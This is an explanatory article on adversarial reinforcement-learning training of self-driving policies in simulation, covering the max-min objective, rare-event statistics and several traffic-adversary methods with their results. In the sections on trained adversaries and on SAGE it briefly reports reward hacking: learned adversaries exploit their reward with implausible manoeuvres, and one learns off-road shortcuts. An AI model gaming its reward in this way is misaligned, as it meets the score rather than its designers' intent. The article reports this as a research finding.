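# Adversarial training of driving policies in simulation, and its limits

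## How a driving policy is trained against an adversary

Adversarial training prepares the software of an automated car for dangerous traffic. Engineers run the car's software in a simulator, a computer model of roads and road users, while a second program alters the traffic to make the driving software perform badly. The driving software learns from its failures, then the second program searches for new ones, and this cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The method comes from robotics research of the late 2010s. It is useful for driving because crashes on real roads are too rare to provide many lessons and too dangerous to practise. It is hard to establish how much safer the resulting cars are on real roads, and the answer depends on how the simulator, the second program and the alternating training work.

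### Policies, scenarios and returns

A *driving policy* is a learned program that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, acceleration or a planned path. The car it controls is the *ego vehicle*. The *adversary* is a second program that creates situations in which the policy does badly. Both programs are usually neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts.

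A simulator runs the policy through *scenarios*, short pieces of traffic that each consist of a road layout, starting positions and the movements of the other road users. At each time step, a fraction of a second long, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, the simulator works out where everything has moved, and a formula assigns a number called the *reward*. The sum of the rewards over a whole scenario is the *return*. Engineers decide what counts as good driving when they write the reward formula. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents the adversarial training method ADV-0, the formula rewards progress along the route and keeping to a target speed, and heavily penalizes collisions and leaving the road.

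Reinforcement learning improves the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes its goal as a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, without being shown the right one, so the same scenario plays out differently each time. If the ego vehicle approaches a slow lorry, it brakes early in some runs and late in others, and some of the late runs end in a collision and a poor return. The learning algorithm compares the returns and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the actions that led to good returns more likely. The runs then start again with the changed policy.

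Early training runs go badly, so they take place in a simulator. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* that most research on new driving algorithms, especially reinforcement learning, stays in simulation because of safety and cost. They add that vehicles that reach near-human level in simulation still perform worse in the real world. This difference is called the *transfer gap*.

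### Why ordinary driving teaches little about crashes

A policy trained on *ordinary driving*, meaning traffic that no adversary has altered, rarely encounters danger. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so improbable, and can arise from so many combinations of weather, road and behaviour, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. For perception, the task of recognising what is on the road, they report that common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. The standard remedies for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

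Suppose that one in a million nine-second pieces of driving contains a dangerous event, and that each update of the policy uses 4,000 pieces drawn at random. A dangerous event would then occur on average once in 2,500 hours of driving, and about 249 of every 250 updates would include none.

Even when a crash does occur, it barely changes the average return. If a policy earns a return of 100 in a normal scenario and loses 1,000 in a crash, one crash per million scenarios lowers its average return by about 0.001. Halving the crash rate would raise the average by about 0.0005, far less than the policy could gain by driving slightly faster.

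Liu and Feng put the problem into mathematical form. A learning algorithm estimates from a random sample the direction in which each parameter should move (the gradient). Write $Y$ for what one piece of driving contributes to this estimate, $\mu$ for the true average of $Y$, and $p$ for the share of dangerous pieces. The *rarity* is $r = -\log_{10} p$, so one in a million has rarity 6. Assume that the ordinary pieces cancel out on average and that dangerous and ordinary pieces make contributions of similar size. For a sample of $n$ pieces, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, is

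$$\frac{E[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}\ \text{ with all pieces,}\qquad \frac{p\,E[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}\ \text{ if the ordinary ones count as zero.}$$

The first variance is at least $1/p = 10^r$ times the second. Ordinary driving adds nothing to the average here, but it still adds noise, and at rarity 6 it makes the variance at least a million times larger. This argument is weakest in assuming that dangerous and ordinary contributions are similar in size. Liu and Feng defend that assumption mainly for the beginning of training, when the parameters are still random. A heavy crash penalty could well make the dangerous contributions larger than the rest, which would shrink the factor in proportion. Even if a factor of a million shrank a good deal, the problem would remain.

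The difficulty also grows as the policy becomes safer, because it meets fewer dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng discuss several remedies, including models that reason better from little data, outside help such as roadside sensors, and training on more of the rare events. Adversarial training fits the last of these, because the adversary creates the rare events.

### What the simulator holds

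Training scenarios are often built from recordings of real traffic. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo that loads its scenarios from a public collection of over 100,000 nine-second recordings, more than 250 hours of driving in dense cities. Each scenario includes the position, heading, speed and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colours of the traffic lights, and the edges of roads and lanes. The first second of the recording provides the starting context. After that, a simple vehicle model turns the policy's acceleration and steering into motion, and the simulator registers a collision when two objects' outlines overlap as seen from above.

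The simulator needs a way to move the other road users. The simplest is *log replay*, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The simulation stays faithful to the recording as long as the policy drives much as the human driver did. If the policy brakes earlier, the car behind does not react and may hit the ego vehicle. Training needs a *closed loop*, a simulation in which the policy's actions change what happens next. Log replay is only partly closed-loop, because the policy controls the ego vehicle but has no effect on how the other road users move.

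Rule-based drivers do react to other cars, most commonly by following the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) devised it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. The model computes a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car in front and the speed at which that gap is closing. On an empty road, the car accelerates towards a preferred speed. In traffic, a braking term grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual one, so halving the actual gap quadruples the braking. The desired gap widens at higher speeds and when the actual gap is closing fast. If stopping behind a stationary obstacle requires twice the driver's comfortable deceleration, the model brakes twice as hard as necessary. This overreaction makes the model collision-free by design,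 which is useful for studying traffic jams but rather unsuitable for crash training. The drivers that Fu and colleagues supply with Waymax keep to their recorded paths and use the model only to adjust their speed, so they brake for the ego vehicle but never swerve into its lane unless the recorded driver did.

A learned traffic model is more flexible. It is a neural network trained on recordings of human driving, and it can yield, hesitate or change lanes in ways that no one wrote down as a rule. But small errors accumulate and carry the simulated cars into positions that the recordings do not cover, where the predictions get worse. The curse of rarity applies here too, since a model trained on recordings with few crashes learns little about how people behave just before one. With any traffic model, learned or not, the driving policy may adapt to the model's quirks. Fu and colleagues found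 that reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated road users, which means that the policy learns habits that work only against them.

Simulators also differ in the input they give the policy. CARLA, a widely used open simulator, renders camera images and other sensor signals, so engineers can train a policy that goes from pixels to steering. Waymax leaves out sensors and supplies exact positions. A policy trained in such a simulator has been trained on traffic decisions, but not on glare or pedestrians the camera missed. Engineers use photorealistic and generative simulators to try to close that part of the transfer gap.

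### The max-min objective

With an adversary in the simulator, the goal of training changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return. Adversarial training looks for the policy whose return is highest when the adversary makes that return as low as it can. This is the *max-min objective*, and for ADV-0 it takes this form:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi\in\Psi}\ J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi),\qquad J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

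- $\pi_\theta$ is the driving policy, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\psi$ stands for the parameters of the adversary, and $\Psi$ is the set of adversaries that the engineers permit, here those whose behaviour remains physically plausible.
- $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ describes how the traffic develops from one step to the next when the adversary $\psi$ has a hand in it.
- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state of the scene and the policy's action at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step.
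- $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything left to chance, so $J$ is the expected return.

For a given policy, the inner minimum is the lowest expected return that any adversary can cause. The outer maximum selects the policy for which this value is highest.

An invented example shows how the max-min objective differs from averaging. Policy A earns 100 in ordinary driving but only 10 when another car cuts in sharply. Policy B is more careful and earns 90 and 60. If sharp cut-ins occur in one of every thousand scenarios, the average return is 99.91 for A and 89.97 for B, so ordinary training favors A. The max-min objective favors B because its worst return is 60, compared with 10 for A. B earns ten points less in the other 999 scenarios, but this does not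 change the result because the objective does not include the probability of a cut-in.

Much therefore depends on $\Psi$. If it includes only mild disturbances, the policy learns little more than it would from ordinary driving. Schott and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which $\Psi$ is so large that the policy would have to do equally well in every conceivable environment. It then gives every action the same probability and so cannot drive.

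This is a zero-sum game, since the adversary loses whatever the policy gains. Some authors write "min-max" instead of "max-min" because they count costs rather than rewards, but the idea is the same. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from two players with opposite rewards and a max-min problem.

### One round of training

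Solving the max-min problem exactly is infeasible in any realistic simulator. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the basis for the driving methods, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of available actions. They instead train the two sides in turns, holding one fixed while the other learns.

For example, a recorded motorway scenario might show the ego vehicle driving in the right-hand lane while another car, slightly ahead in the next lane, stays in its lane. The adversary replaces the other car's path with one that cuts in front of the ego vehicle. The policy drives the altered scenario in closed loop, brakes too late and hits the other car, and the return is far lower than in the original recording.

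The adversary and the policy can both learn from such runs, in alternation. First, the policy stays fixed while the learning algorithm makes cut-ins of this kind more likely, because they lowered the policy's return. Then the adversary stays fixed while the policy drives many altered scenarios, and reinforcement learning makes earlier braking or a larger gap more likely. In the next round, the same cut-in lowers the return less, so the adversary's updates favour another manoeuvre, perhaps a car that brakes hard just after merging. The policy then trains against that manoeuvre.

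ADV-0 follows this pattern with some shortcuts. A traffic model generates several paths for the other car, and the method uses the policy's recent drives to estimate its return against each one, which takes much less computation than simulating them all. It then adjusts the model to generate more paths with low estimated returns. A *traffic prior*, a model of how likely each movement is in ordinary traffic, keeps the paths plausible. Other methods generate their attacks quite differently but keep the same alternation.

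Adversarial training differs from training on a fixed collection of difficult scenarios because the adversary also learns. Pinto and colleagues warn that a policy can overfit to an adversary that never changes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* similarly criticizes the many driving methods that generate hard scenarios by a fixed recipe and then train on them. As the policy improves, its remaining weaknesses shift to scenarios that the recipe rarely produces. An adversary that learns can follow these shifts, but each side then trains against a changing opponent, and the alternating training can become unstable.

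### From robots to cars

Pinto and colleagues worked with five simulated bodies rather than cars, among them a pendulum on a cart, a hopping leg and a two-legged walker. Their adversary pushed and pulled at chosen points such as the feet. They wanted to address the transfer gap, in which a robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over in reality because the friction or its own weight differs from the model. They considered it infeasible to list every such parameter and train for all the variations, so they used an old idea from control engineering and treated errors in the model as extra forces on the system. Unexpected friction, for instance, acts as a force against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands the worst forces an adversary can apply should then also withstand model errors that nobody listed.

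Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. On the four harder tasks, the adversarially trained policies had the higher average return, even with no adversary present in the test, and they were more robust to changes in mass and friction. On two of those four tasks, however, the best conventional policy scored slightly higher than the best adversarially trained one (358 against 354, and 3,614 against 3,590). All the tests were run in simulation, with the changed masses and frictions standing in for reality. Pinto and colleagues also noticed that the adversary's strength must be chosen carefully, because very large forces made learning unstable and a strong enough adversary can always prevent success.

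Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer were among the first to apply the method to driving, in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which they had presented at a conference in 2018. In their scenario, the ego vehicle starts at 10 metres per second in the middle of a straight three-lane road and has up to ten seconds to reach and hold a randomly chosen lane. There is no other traffic, and a "collision" means leaving the road. At each 0.05-second step, the adversary can disturb the acceleration and steering controls by up to 20 per cent of their maximum, or 0.6 metres per second squared and 4 degrees.

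This adversary represents the simulator's errors. Ma and colleagues had observed that their test car's steering responded to commands less promptly than the simulated car's, and they wanted a policy that could cope with such a mismatch. They compared a conventionally trained policy with four adversarially trained ones, one for each combination of two training procedures and two ways of rewarding the adversary. One procedure was the alternation used by Pinto and colleagues. In the other, fictitious self-play, each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. The adversary's reward was either purely zero-sum or included a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance, which discouraged it from overwhelming a policy that was still weak.

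Only one of the four combinations, fictitious self-play with the bonus, clearly improved on the conventional policy. In tests on a changed simulated car, with either a limit on how fast the steering could turn or different axle distances, it left the road less often but drove slightly less efficiently. Most of the other combinations did worse than the conventional policy on both safety and efficiency. Ma and colleagues suspect that the adversary grew too strong and the policy could not recover. The plain max-min method therefore failed in one of its earliest driving experiments. The researchers planned trials on the real vehicle but had not yet run them.

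*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues, 2018), published in the same year, used an adversary to represent an actual attacker. The car follows another and estimates its speed from four sources: a camera, a radar, radio messages from the car ahead and a roadside sensor. The attacker falsifies these readings within set limits to disturb the safe distance between the cars, while the following car learns how much weight to give each source. The mathematics is close to that of Ma and colleagues, although their adversary represented inaccuracies in the simulator, a very different danger from a hacker. Neither study had an adversary that drives other cars in traffic, as the one in ADV-0 does.

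### Adversarial testing and random variation

Adversarial *testing* uses much the same methods as adversarial training but leaves the policy unchanged. An adversary searches for scenarios in which the policy fails, and engineers get a list of those failures. Ma and colleagues did this in their evaluation, training a new adversary against each finished policy to measure how far its performance fell. Sharif (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, treats testing and retraining as separate steps. An adversarial car first finds states in which the driving policy fails. Retraining the policy on those cases then reduces collisions and steering errors that take the car off the road. Much of the research on generating dangerous traffic finds failures but doesn't retrain the policy on them.

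Domain randomisation, or random variation of the simulator, changes the policy without using an adversary. Engineers draw properties such as friction, mass or sensor noise at random for each training run, hoping that the real world will fall within the range. They draw these values regardless of where the policy is weak, so rare combinations stay rare. If a policy fails only when five independent properties all lie in the worst tenth of their range, random draws produce that case once in 100,000 runs. An adversary that controls the same five properties can learn to produce it in nearly every run. The policy then trains on the failure more than its real frequency would justify, and may drive worse in ordinary conditions as a result. Randomisation is simpler because the simulator has no second learner. The range of conditions stays the same throughout training, and there is no adversary to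 overpower the policy.

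## How the adversary creates dangerous traffic

An adversary can interfere with the vehicle's own motion, the policy's observations, or the movements of other road users. The last comes closest to what people usually mean by dangerous traffic. It is also the hardest to do well, because the road users' behaviour must be both harmful and believable.

### Forces, observations and movements

Adversarial forces act on the ego vehicle after the policy has chosen its action. Pinto and colleagues applied such forces to simulated robots, and Ma and colleagues disturbed a car's acceleration and steering. The car adversary could change only those two values at each time step, so a policy trained against it does not learn how to respond to a driver who runs a red light.

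False observations change what the policy perceives but not the traffic itself. If the car ahead is 20 metres away and the adversary makes the policy read 24, the policy brakes late even though nobody has driven dangerously. In the study by Ferdowsi and colleagues, the attacker falsified speed readings in this way. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, adversarial methods for driving have mainly targeted perception. In *CAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) also describe decision-making as much less explored than attacks on cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

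An adversary that moves another car has far more to decide. In the Waymo recordings, it typically controls eight seconds of movement at ten steps per second. Each step has two coordinates and a heading, so one car's path consists of 240 numbers. Almost any random choice of those numbers describes a path no car could follow. Researchers have tackled this problem in four main ways.

### A driver trained to cause failures

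One approach is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary controls a car near the ego vehicle, observes the scene at every time step and chooses an acceleration and a steering angle. Its reward is the driving policy's loss or a bonus for a collision. It can respond during the scenario, so if the ego vehicle swerves, the adversary's car can swerve after it.

Zhang and colleagues mention two early examples. Wachi (2019) used reinforcement learning to make player and non-player vehicles compete. A method called L2C learned where to place a cyclist and when to start it moving so that it would hit the target vehicle.

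An adversary rewarded for collisions gets the same bonus for a crash caused by crossing the central reservation at full speed as for one caused by a believable cut-in. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, warn that adversaries trained by reinforcement learning tend to exploit their reward in unrealistic ways unless engineers design it meticulously. Training can also fail to converge, as it did in preliminary experiments for ADV-0 with a standard reinforcement-learning adversary trained from scratch on recorded traffic.

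GOOSE, a method from 2024, makes the adversary's task easier by having it move the control points of a smooth curve that the car follows, instead of steering at each step. In the comparison that accompanies ADV-0, however, a trained policy collided in only 13.88 per cent of scenes under GOOSE's attack, compared with 16.80 per cent in the original recordings without an attack. GOOSE's paths also scored by far the worst for unnatural motion in Nie and colleagues' tests against a replayed ego vehicle, with a penalty of 21.32 compared with about 2 to 6 for the other methods.

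### Optimising a trajectory directly

Direct optimisation starts from one recorded scene and changes another car's path until the policy fails, without using a learned adversary. AdvSim (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) was an early method of this kind. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvSim as perturbing the trajectories of other road users with a kinematic model, which calculates how a vehicle moves, and optimising them with a black-box adversarial loss. A black-box optimiser tries a change, receives a score for how badly the policy did, and uses the scores to pick the next change, all without access to the inside of the policy.

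Later methods used more information. KING (2022) calculates how small changes to the other car's controls would affect its distance from the ego vehicle, then adjusts the controls to reduce that distance. To make this calculation possible, it uses a simplified motion model that treats the car as a bicycle. AdvTrajOpt (2022) adjusts the points along the path directly, bringing them back within fixed limits after each adjustment. STRIVE (2022) searches a compressed representation learned from real traffic, in which most points correspond to reasonable driving.

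Any such search starts over with every scene, which is a serious drawback for training. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 153 seconds per scene for STRIVE. At that speed, generating attacks for 10,000 scenarios one after another would take almost 18 days. The policy would have changed many times by then, and the early attacks would be out of date.

### Choosing among predicted movements

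CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) chooses from a short list of paths instead of running the long search. DenseTNT, a traffic model trained on recordings, predicts 32 paths that another car might take and gives each a probability. CAT picks the path most likely to occur together with a collision. It makes only one car per scene adversarial, one that the recording already labels as relevant to the ego vehicle, and adjusts the others only to keep them from running into each other.

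Write $X$ for the map and the first second of recorded movement, $Y^{\text{other}}$ for a future path of the other car and $Y^{\text{ego}}$ for one of the ego vehicle. CAT selects

$$\arg\max_{Y^{\text{other}}}\ P(Y^{\text{other}}\mid X)\sum_{Y^{\text{ego}}}P(Y^{\text{ego}}\mid Y^{\text{other}},X)\;P(\text{collision}\mid Y^{\text{ego}},Y^{\text{other}}).$$

The product comes from Bayes' rule, assuming that the ego vehicle reacts to the other car but not vice versa.

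- $P(Y^{\text{other}}\mid X)$ is the traffic prior. It lowers the score of paths that people rarely drive.
- $P(Y^{\text{ego}}\mid Y^{\text{other}},X)$ is the probability that the policy responds to the other car with this particular path.
- $P(\text{collision}\mid Y^{\text{ego}},Y^{\text{other}})$ is the probability that the two paths lead to a crash.

The traffic model supplies the prior directly. CAT estimates the policy's response from the last five paths that the policy drove in the scene, weighting each by the probability of the actions that produced it. To calculate the collision factor, it checks whether the outlines of the two cars overlap. The factor is $0.99^k$ if they first overlap at step $k$, and zero if they never overlap. Later crashes count less because predictions become less reliable further ahead, so the factor is 0.82 for a crash after two seconds and 0.45 for one after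 eight seconds.

This process takes 3.34 seconds per scene, or 0.66 seconds with a single stored path. It uses stored paths as a shortcut for estimating the policy's response. These paths come from earlier runs against different traffic, so they do not show how the policy would react to the new attack. In practice, the second factor is therefore the same for all 32 candidates.

### Reweighting and tuning the traffic model

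ADV-0 also starts from DenseTNT's predictions. Unlike CAT, it scores each path by the policy's return rather than the chance of a collision, and it retrains the traffic model as the policy changes.

Its adversary looks for a distribution of paths $P$ that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\left[J(\pi_\theta,Y)\right]+\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{prior}})$$

as small as possible. $J(\pi_\theta,Y)$ is the policy's expected return when the other car drives path $Y$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's choices depart from ordinary traffic, and the *temperature* $\tau$ is the price of each unit of departure. This problem has an exact solution:

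$$P^*(Y\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(Y\mid X)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi_\theta,Y)}{\tau}\right).$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each path's probability is proportional to its prior probability times a factor that grows exponentially as the policy's return falls.

Suppose the other car on a motorway has three possible paths. It can stay in its lane, merge in front of the ego vehicle (the car the policy controls) and drive so slowly that the ego vehicle gets stuck behind it, or cut in so sharply that the ego vehicle hits it.

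| Path of the other car | Prior | Policy's return | exp(−return/10) | Prior × factor | New probability, τ = 10 | New probability, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 50 | 0.00674 | 0.00606 | 47.5% | 6.7% |
| Merges and crawls | 0.08 | 30 | 0.04979 | 0.00398 | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Cuts in sharply, crash | 0.02 | 20 | 0.13534 | 0.00271 | 21.2% | 60.5% |

At a temperature of 10, the sharp cut-in becomes about ten times as likely as in ordinary traffic, but the car still stays in its lane almost half the time. The policy's average return drops from 47.8 to 37.4. At a temperature of 5, a crash becomes the most likely outcome and the average return falls to 25.3. As the temperature approaches zero, the adversary always chooses the cut-in, and at very high temperatures it drives like ordinary traffic.

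#### Estimating the return

To avoid simulating all 32 candidates, ADV-0, like CAT, reuses the policy's $N=5$ most recent paths in the scene:

$$\hat J(Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{\text{proxy}}(Y_i^{\text{ego}},Y).$$

The function $R_{\text{proxy}}$ follows a stored path of the ego vehicle alongside the candidate path. It adds one point for each metre of progress and 10 for reaching the destination, and subtracts 10 for a collision or leaving the road. It stops counting at the first of these events. If the policy has never driven the scene, it drives once against the unaltered recording to provide a first path.

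Suppose five stored paths each cover 40 metres and reach the destination, so each is worth 50 points. If the candidate car overlaps three of them after 25 metres, those three are each worth 25 − 10 = 15 points instead. The estimated return is then (3 × 15 + 2 × 50) / 5 = 29.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* checks this estimate against 12,800 full simulations in which the policy could react. When two candidates differed clearly in their true returns, the estimate ranked them correctly 80 per cent of the time. It identified the worst candidate in 61 per cent of cases. The attacks it selected lowered the policy's return to 29.9 on average, compared with 27.6 for the worst candidates according to full simulation. The estimate therefore selects slightly weaker attacks but needs much less computation, which is a reasonable trade-off for choosing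 training scenarios.

#### Learning from preferences

ADV-0 picks one of the 32 candidates at random, weighting each by $\exp(-\hat J/\tau)$. The weights leave out the prior because the traffic model already proposes common movements more often than rare ones. But ADV-0 cannot pick a dangerous movement that the model has not proposed. If the sharp cut-in has a prior probability of 2 per cent and the 32 candidates are independent draws, 52 per cent of candidate sets will not contain it.

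ADV-0 therefore tunes the traffic model itself, with a technique that language-model developers use to fit chatbots to human preferences. It compares candidates from the same scene in pairs and labels the one with the lower estimated return as preferred. It discards pairs whose returns are too close, or whose paths are nearly the same, since errors in the estimate could easily reverse their order. With $Y_w$ for the preferred path and $Y_l$ for the other, training minimises

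$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(Y_w,Y_l)\in B}\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)}-\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right]\right).$$

$G_\psi$ is the traffic model being trained, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $B$ is a batch of pairs, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. The loss falls when training makes the preferred path more likely relative to the other path than it was under the original model. In the motorway example, the update would favour the cut-in over the crawling car, and both over the car that stays in its lane. The constant $Z$, which nobody can calculate for all possible paths, cancels out because each comparison involves two paths in the same scene.

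The labels come from the policy's latest drives, so the preferences change as the policy learns. This tuning lengthens a million-step training run from 4.5 to 5.9 hours on two GPUs.

Unlike the formula, the practical method favours low returns twice, first when the tuned model proposes paths and again when the selection step chooses among them. The policy may therefore train in harsher traffic than $P^*$.

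### Failures without a collision

An adversary that looks only for collisions ignores the crawling car in the motorway example, even though that car lowers the policy's score by 20 points. A policy can also fail by stopping at a junction and never setting off again, or by swerving off the road to avoid another car. If the policy gives way to every threat and makes no progress, a collision-only adversary can no longer cause it to fail in the way it is looking for.

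Scoring by return finds more failures other than crashes. In one test for ADV-0, an adversary that scored only collisions made the policy crash in 57 per cent of runs and fail in some other way in 8 per cent. When the adversary used estimated returns, crashes fell slightly to 51 per cent and other failures rose to 21 per cent. The policy's average return was also lower, at 29.9 compared with 34.6.

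The estimate from stored paths, however, cannot detect stalling directly. A stored path of the ego vehicle has a fixed length and a fixed distance from the edge of the road, so a candidate can lower the path's score only by overlapping the path. In the example of the crawling car, a stored path probably runs into the car at full speed and the estimate counts a crash, whereas in the actual run the policy brakes and gets stuck. An early overlap lowers the score most because it cancels the rest of the route, so the estimate favours attacks that block the road early.

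The reward formula also limits what a return-based adversary searches for. ADV-0's formula has no term for harsh braking, so forcing the policy to brake violently doesn't help the adversary unless the policy also loses progress or speed. A collision lowers the return by 10 points plus everything the policy would still have earned, so a crash near the end of a route can lower it less than getting stuck at the start.

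### How often the attacks succeed

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares attack methods against three kinds of ego vehicle. The replayed vehicle repeats its recorded path whatever happens. The rule-based driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model and brakes for cars ahead. The trained policy learned to drive through reinforcement learning on unaltered recordings. The rule-based interceptor in the table is a simple hand-written attack that steers the other car along a smooth curve into the ego vehicle's path.

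| Source of the other car's path | Collisions, replayed vehicle | Collisions, rule-based driver | Collisions, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording, no attack | – | 19.03% | 16.80% |
| GOOSE | 20.46% | 24.48% | 13.88% |
| KING | 23.28% | 24.49% | 21.26% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 69.64% | 26.92% | 28.95% |
| CAT | 90.08% | 43.13% | 36.84% |
| ADV-0 | 91.10% | 45.83% | 40.68% |
| Rule-based interceptor | 100.00% | 74.70% | 69.64% |

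CAT and ADV-0 hit the replayed vehicle in about nine scenes out of ten, but the other two drivers in fewer than half. The test procedure explains much of this drop. The ego vehicle first drives the scene without an attack. The adversary then plans a path to hit it on that route, and the attacking car follows this path to the end without correcting it. A replayed vehicle repeats its original drive, so it reaches the planned collision point on time. A driver that sees the attacking car coming and brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds is 6 metres behind that point, more than a car's length, so the attacking car passes in front.

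Braking does not help against every attack. The rule-based driver keeps to its path and cannot swerve, so a car can still hit it from the side. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable for any driver.

The trained policy already crashes in 16.80 per cent of scenes with unaltered traffic, so ADV-0 adds about 24 percentage points and CAT about 20. ADV-0's lead over CAT is consistent but small, at 1.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points for the three kinds of ego vehicle. Most of ADV-0's strength comes from choosing well among the traffic model's predictions. When the original model chose paths by their ordinary probabilities, the trained policy collided in 12.49 per cent of scenes. Selecting paths by estimated return raised this to 36.30 per cent, and tuning the model added only another 4.4 points. Tuning had a larger effect on the variety of attacks, raising the share with rare types of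 movement from 14 to 25 per cent.

These percentages depend on the test. In their own evaluation, Zhang and colleagues found that CAT, with one stored path to work from, caused collisions in 71 per cent of scenes with a rule-based driver and 62 per cent with a trained policy. With five stored paths, the rates were 86 and 69 per cent. Nie and colleagues measured only 30.33 per cent for CAT against their trained policy. The drivers clearly differed, since the rule-based driver in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation crashed in 34 per cent of scenes even without an attack, almost twice the rate in ADV-0's test. Comparing two attack methods therefore means little unless both faced the same drivers.

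### Strength against plausibility

The crude interceptor beats every learned method in the table, and for the trained policy it beats ADV-0 by 29 points. But a policy trained on impossible manoeuvres learns to avoid dangers that real cars can't create, so researchers use a traffic model to make the adversary more plausible, even though this makes it weaker.

A traffic prior does not guarantee plausible movements. An exponential factor can outweigh a very small prior probability, as it did for the sharp cut-in at a temperature of 5. The prior is also least reliable for the rare movements that the adversary tends to select. In ADV-0's tests, a penalty for implausible paths averaged 9.8 for random predictions, 11.4 for attacks selected by estimated return and 12.0 for attacks selected by collision alone. Nie and colleagues observed that collision-seeking methods, including CAT, can produce cars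 that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns.

Their own method, SAGE, tunes the traffic model on pairs of paths, as ADV-0 does, but always prefers a path that stays on the road to one that does not, however dangerous the second is. It compares danger and realism only when both paths comply with the map. If a method instead only subtracts a penalty for leaving the road, a valuable enough collision may outweigh the penalty. Nearly 90 per cent of the paths SAGE generated complied with the map. When the researchers removed the constraint, the model learned to take shortcuts off the road.

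SAGE also lets engineers adjust the strength of the attack after training. It tunes two copies of the traffic model, one mainly for danger and one mainly for realism, and then mixes their parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The generator is the realistic copy at $\lambda=0$ and the dangerous copy at $\lambda=1$. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, but it works here, Nie and colleagues argue, because both copies started from the same model and stayed close to it. During training, they raise $\lambda$ step by step so that the policy trains against mild attacks first.

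Their measurements show the drawback of plausibility. The penalties in the table come from tests against the replayed vehicle, and lower values are better.

| Adversary | Collisions, replayed vehicle | Collisions, trained policy | Unnatural behaviour | Crossing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based interceptor | 100.00% | 65.57% | 2.80 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.85% | 30.33% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0 | 16.26% | 11.20% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
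| SAGE, adversarial weight 0.5 | 50.41% | 13.66% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 1 | 76.15% | 28.42% | 1.43 | 1.08 |

At full strength, SAGE hits the trained policy almost as often as CAT and crosses far fewer lines. Against the replayed vehicle, its collision rate is nearly 19 points lower than CAT's. The comparison favours SAGE, because its training rewards low realism penalties and CAT's does not. Still, the gap in line crossings is too large to dismiss, and crossing a solid line is an offence regardless of how realism is scored.

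Liu and colleagues' method, Adv-BMT, starts with the crash. It picks a moment on a path the ego vehicle has driven and places a new car there so that the two outlines overlap. The new car has a random heading and a speed near the ego vehicle's. A traffic model that can predict backwards in time then works out, in half-second steps, how the new car could have got there. The other road users keep to their recorded movements, although an optional second pass lets them react. Because it starts with the crash, the method needs no recordings of real collisions, and varying the heading and moment produces many different crashes from one scene.

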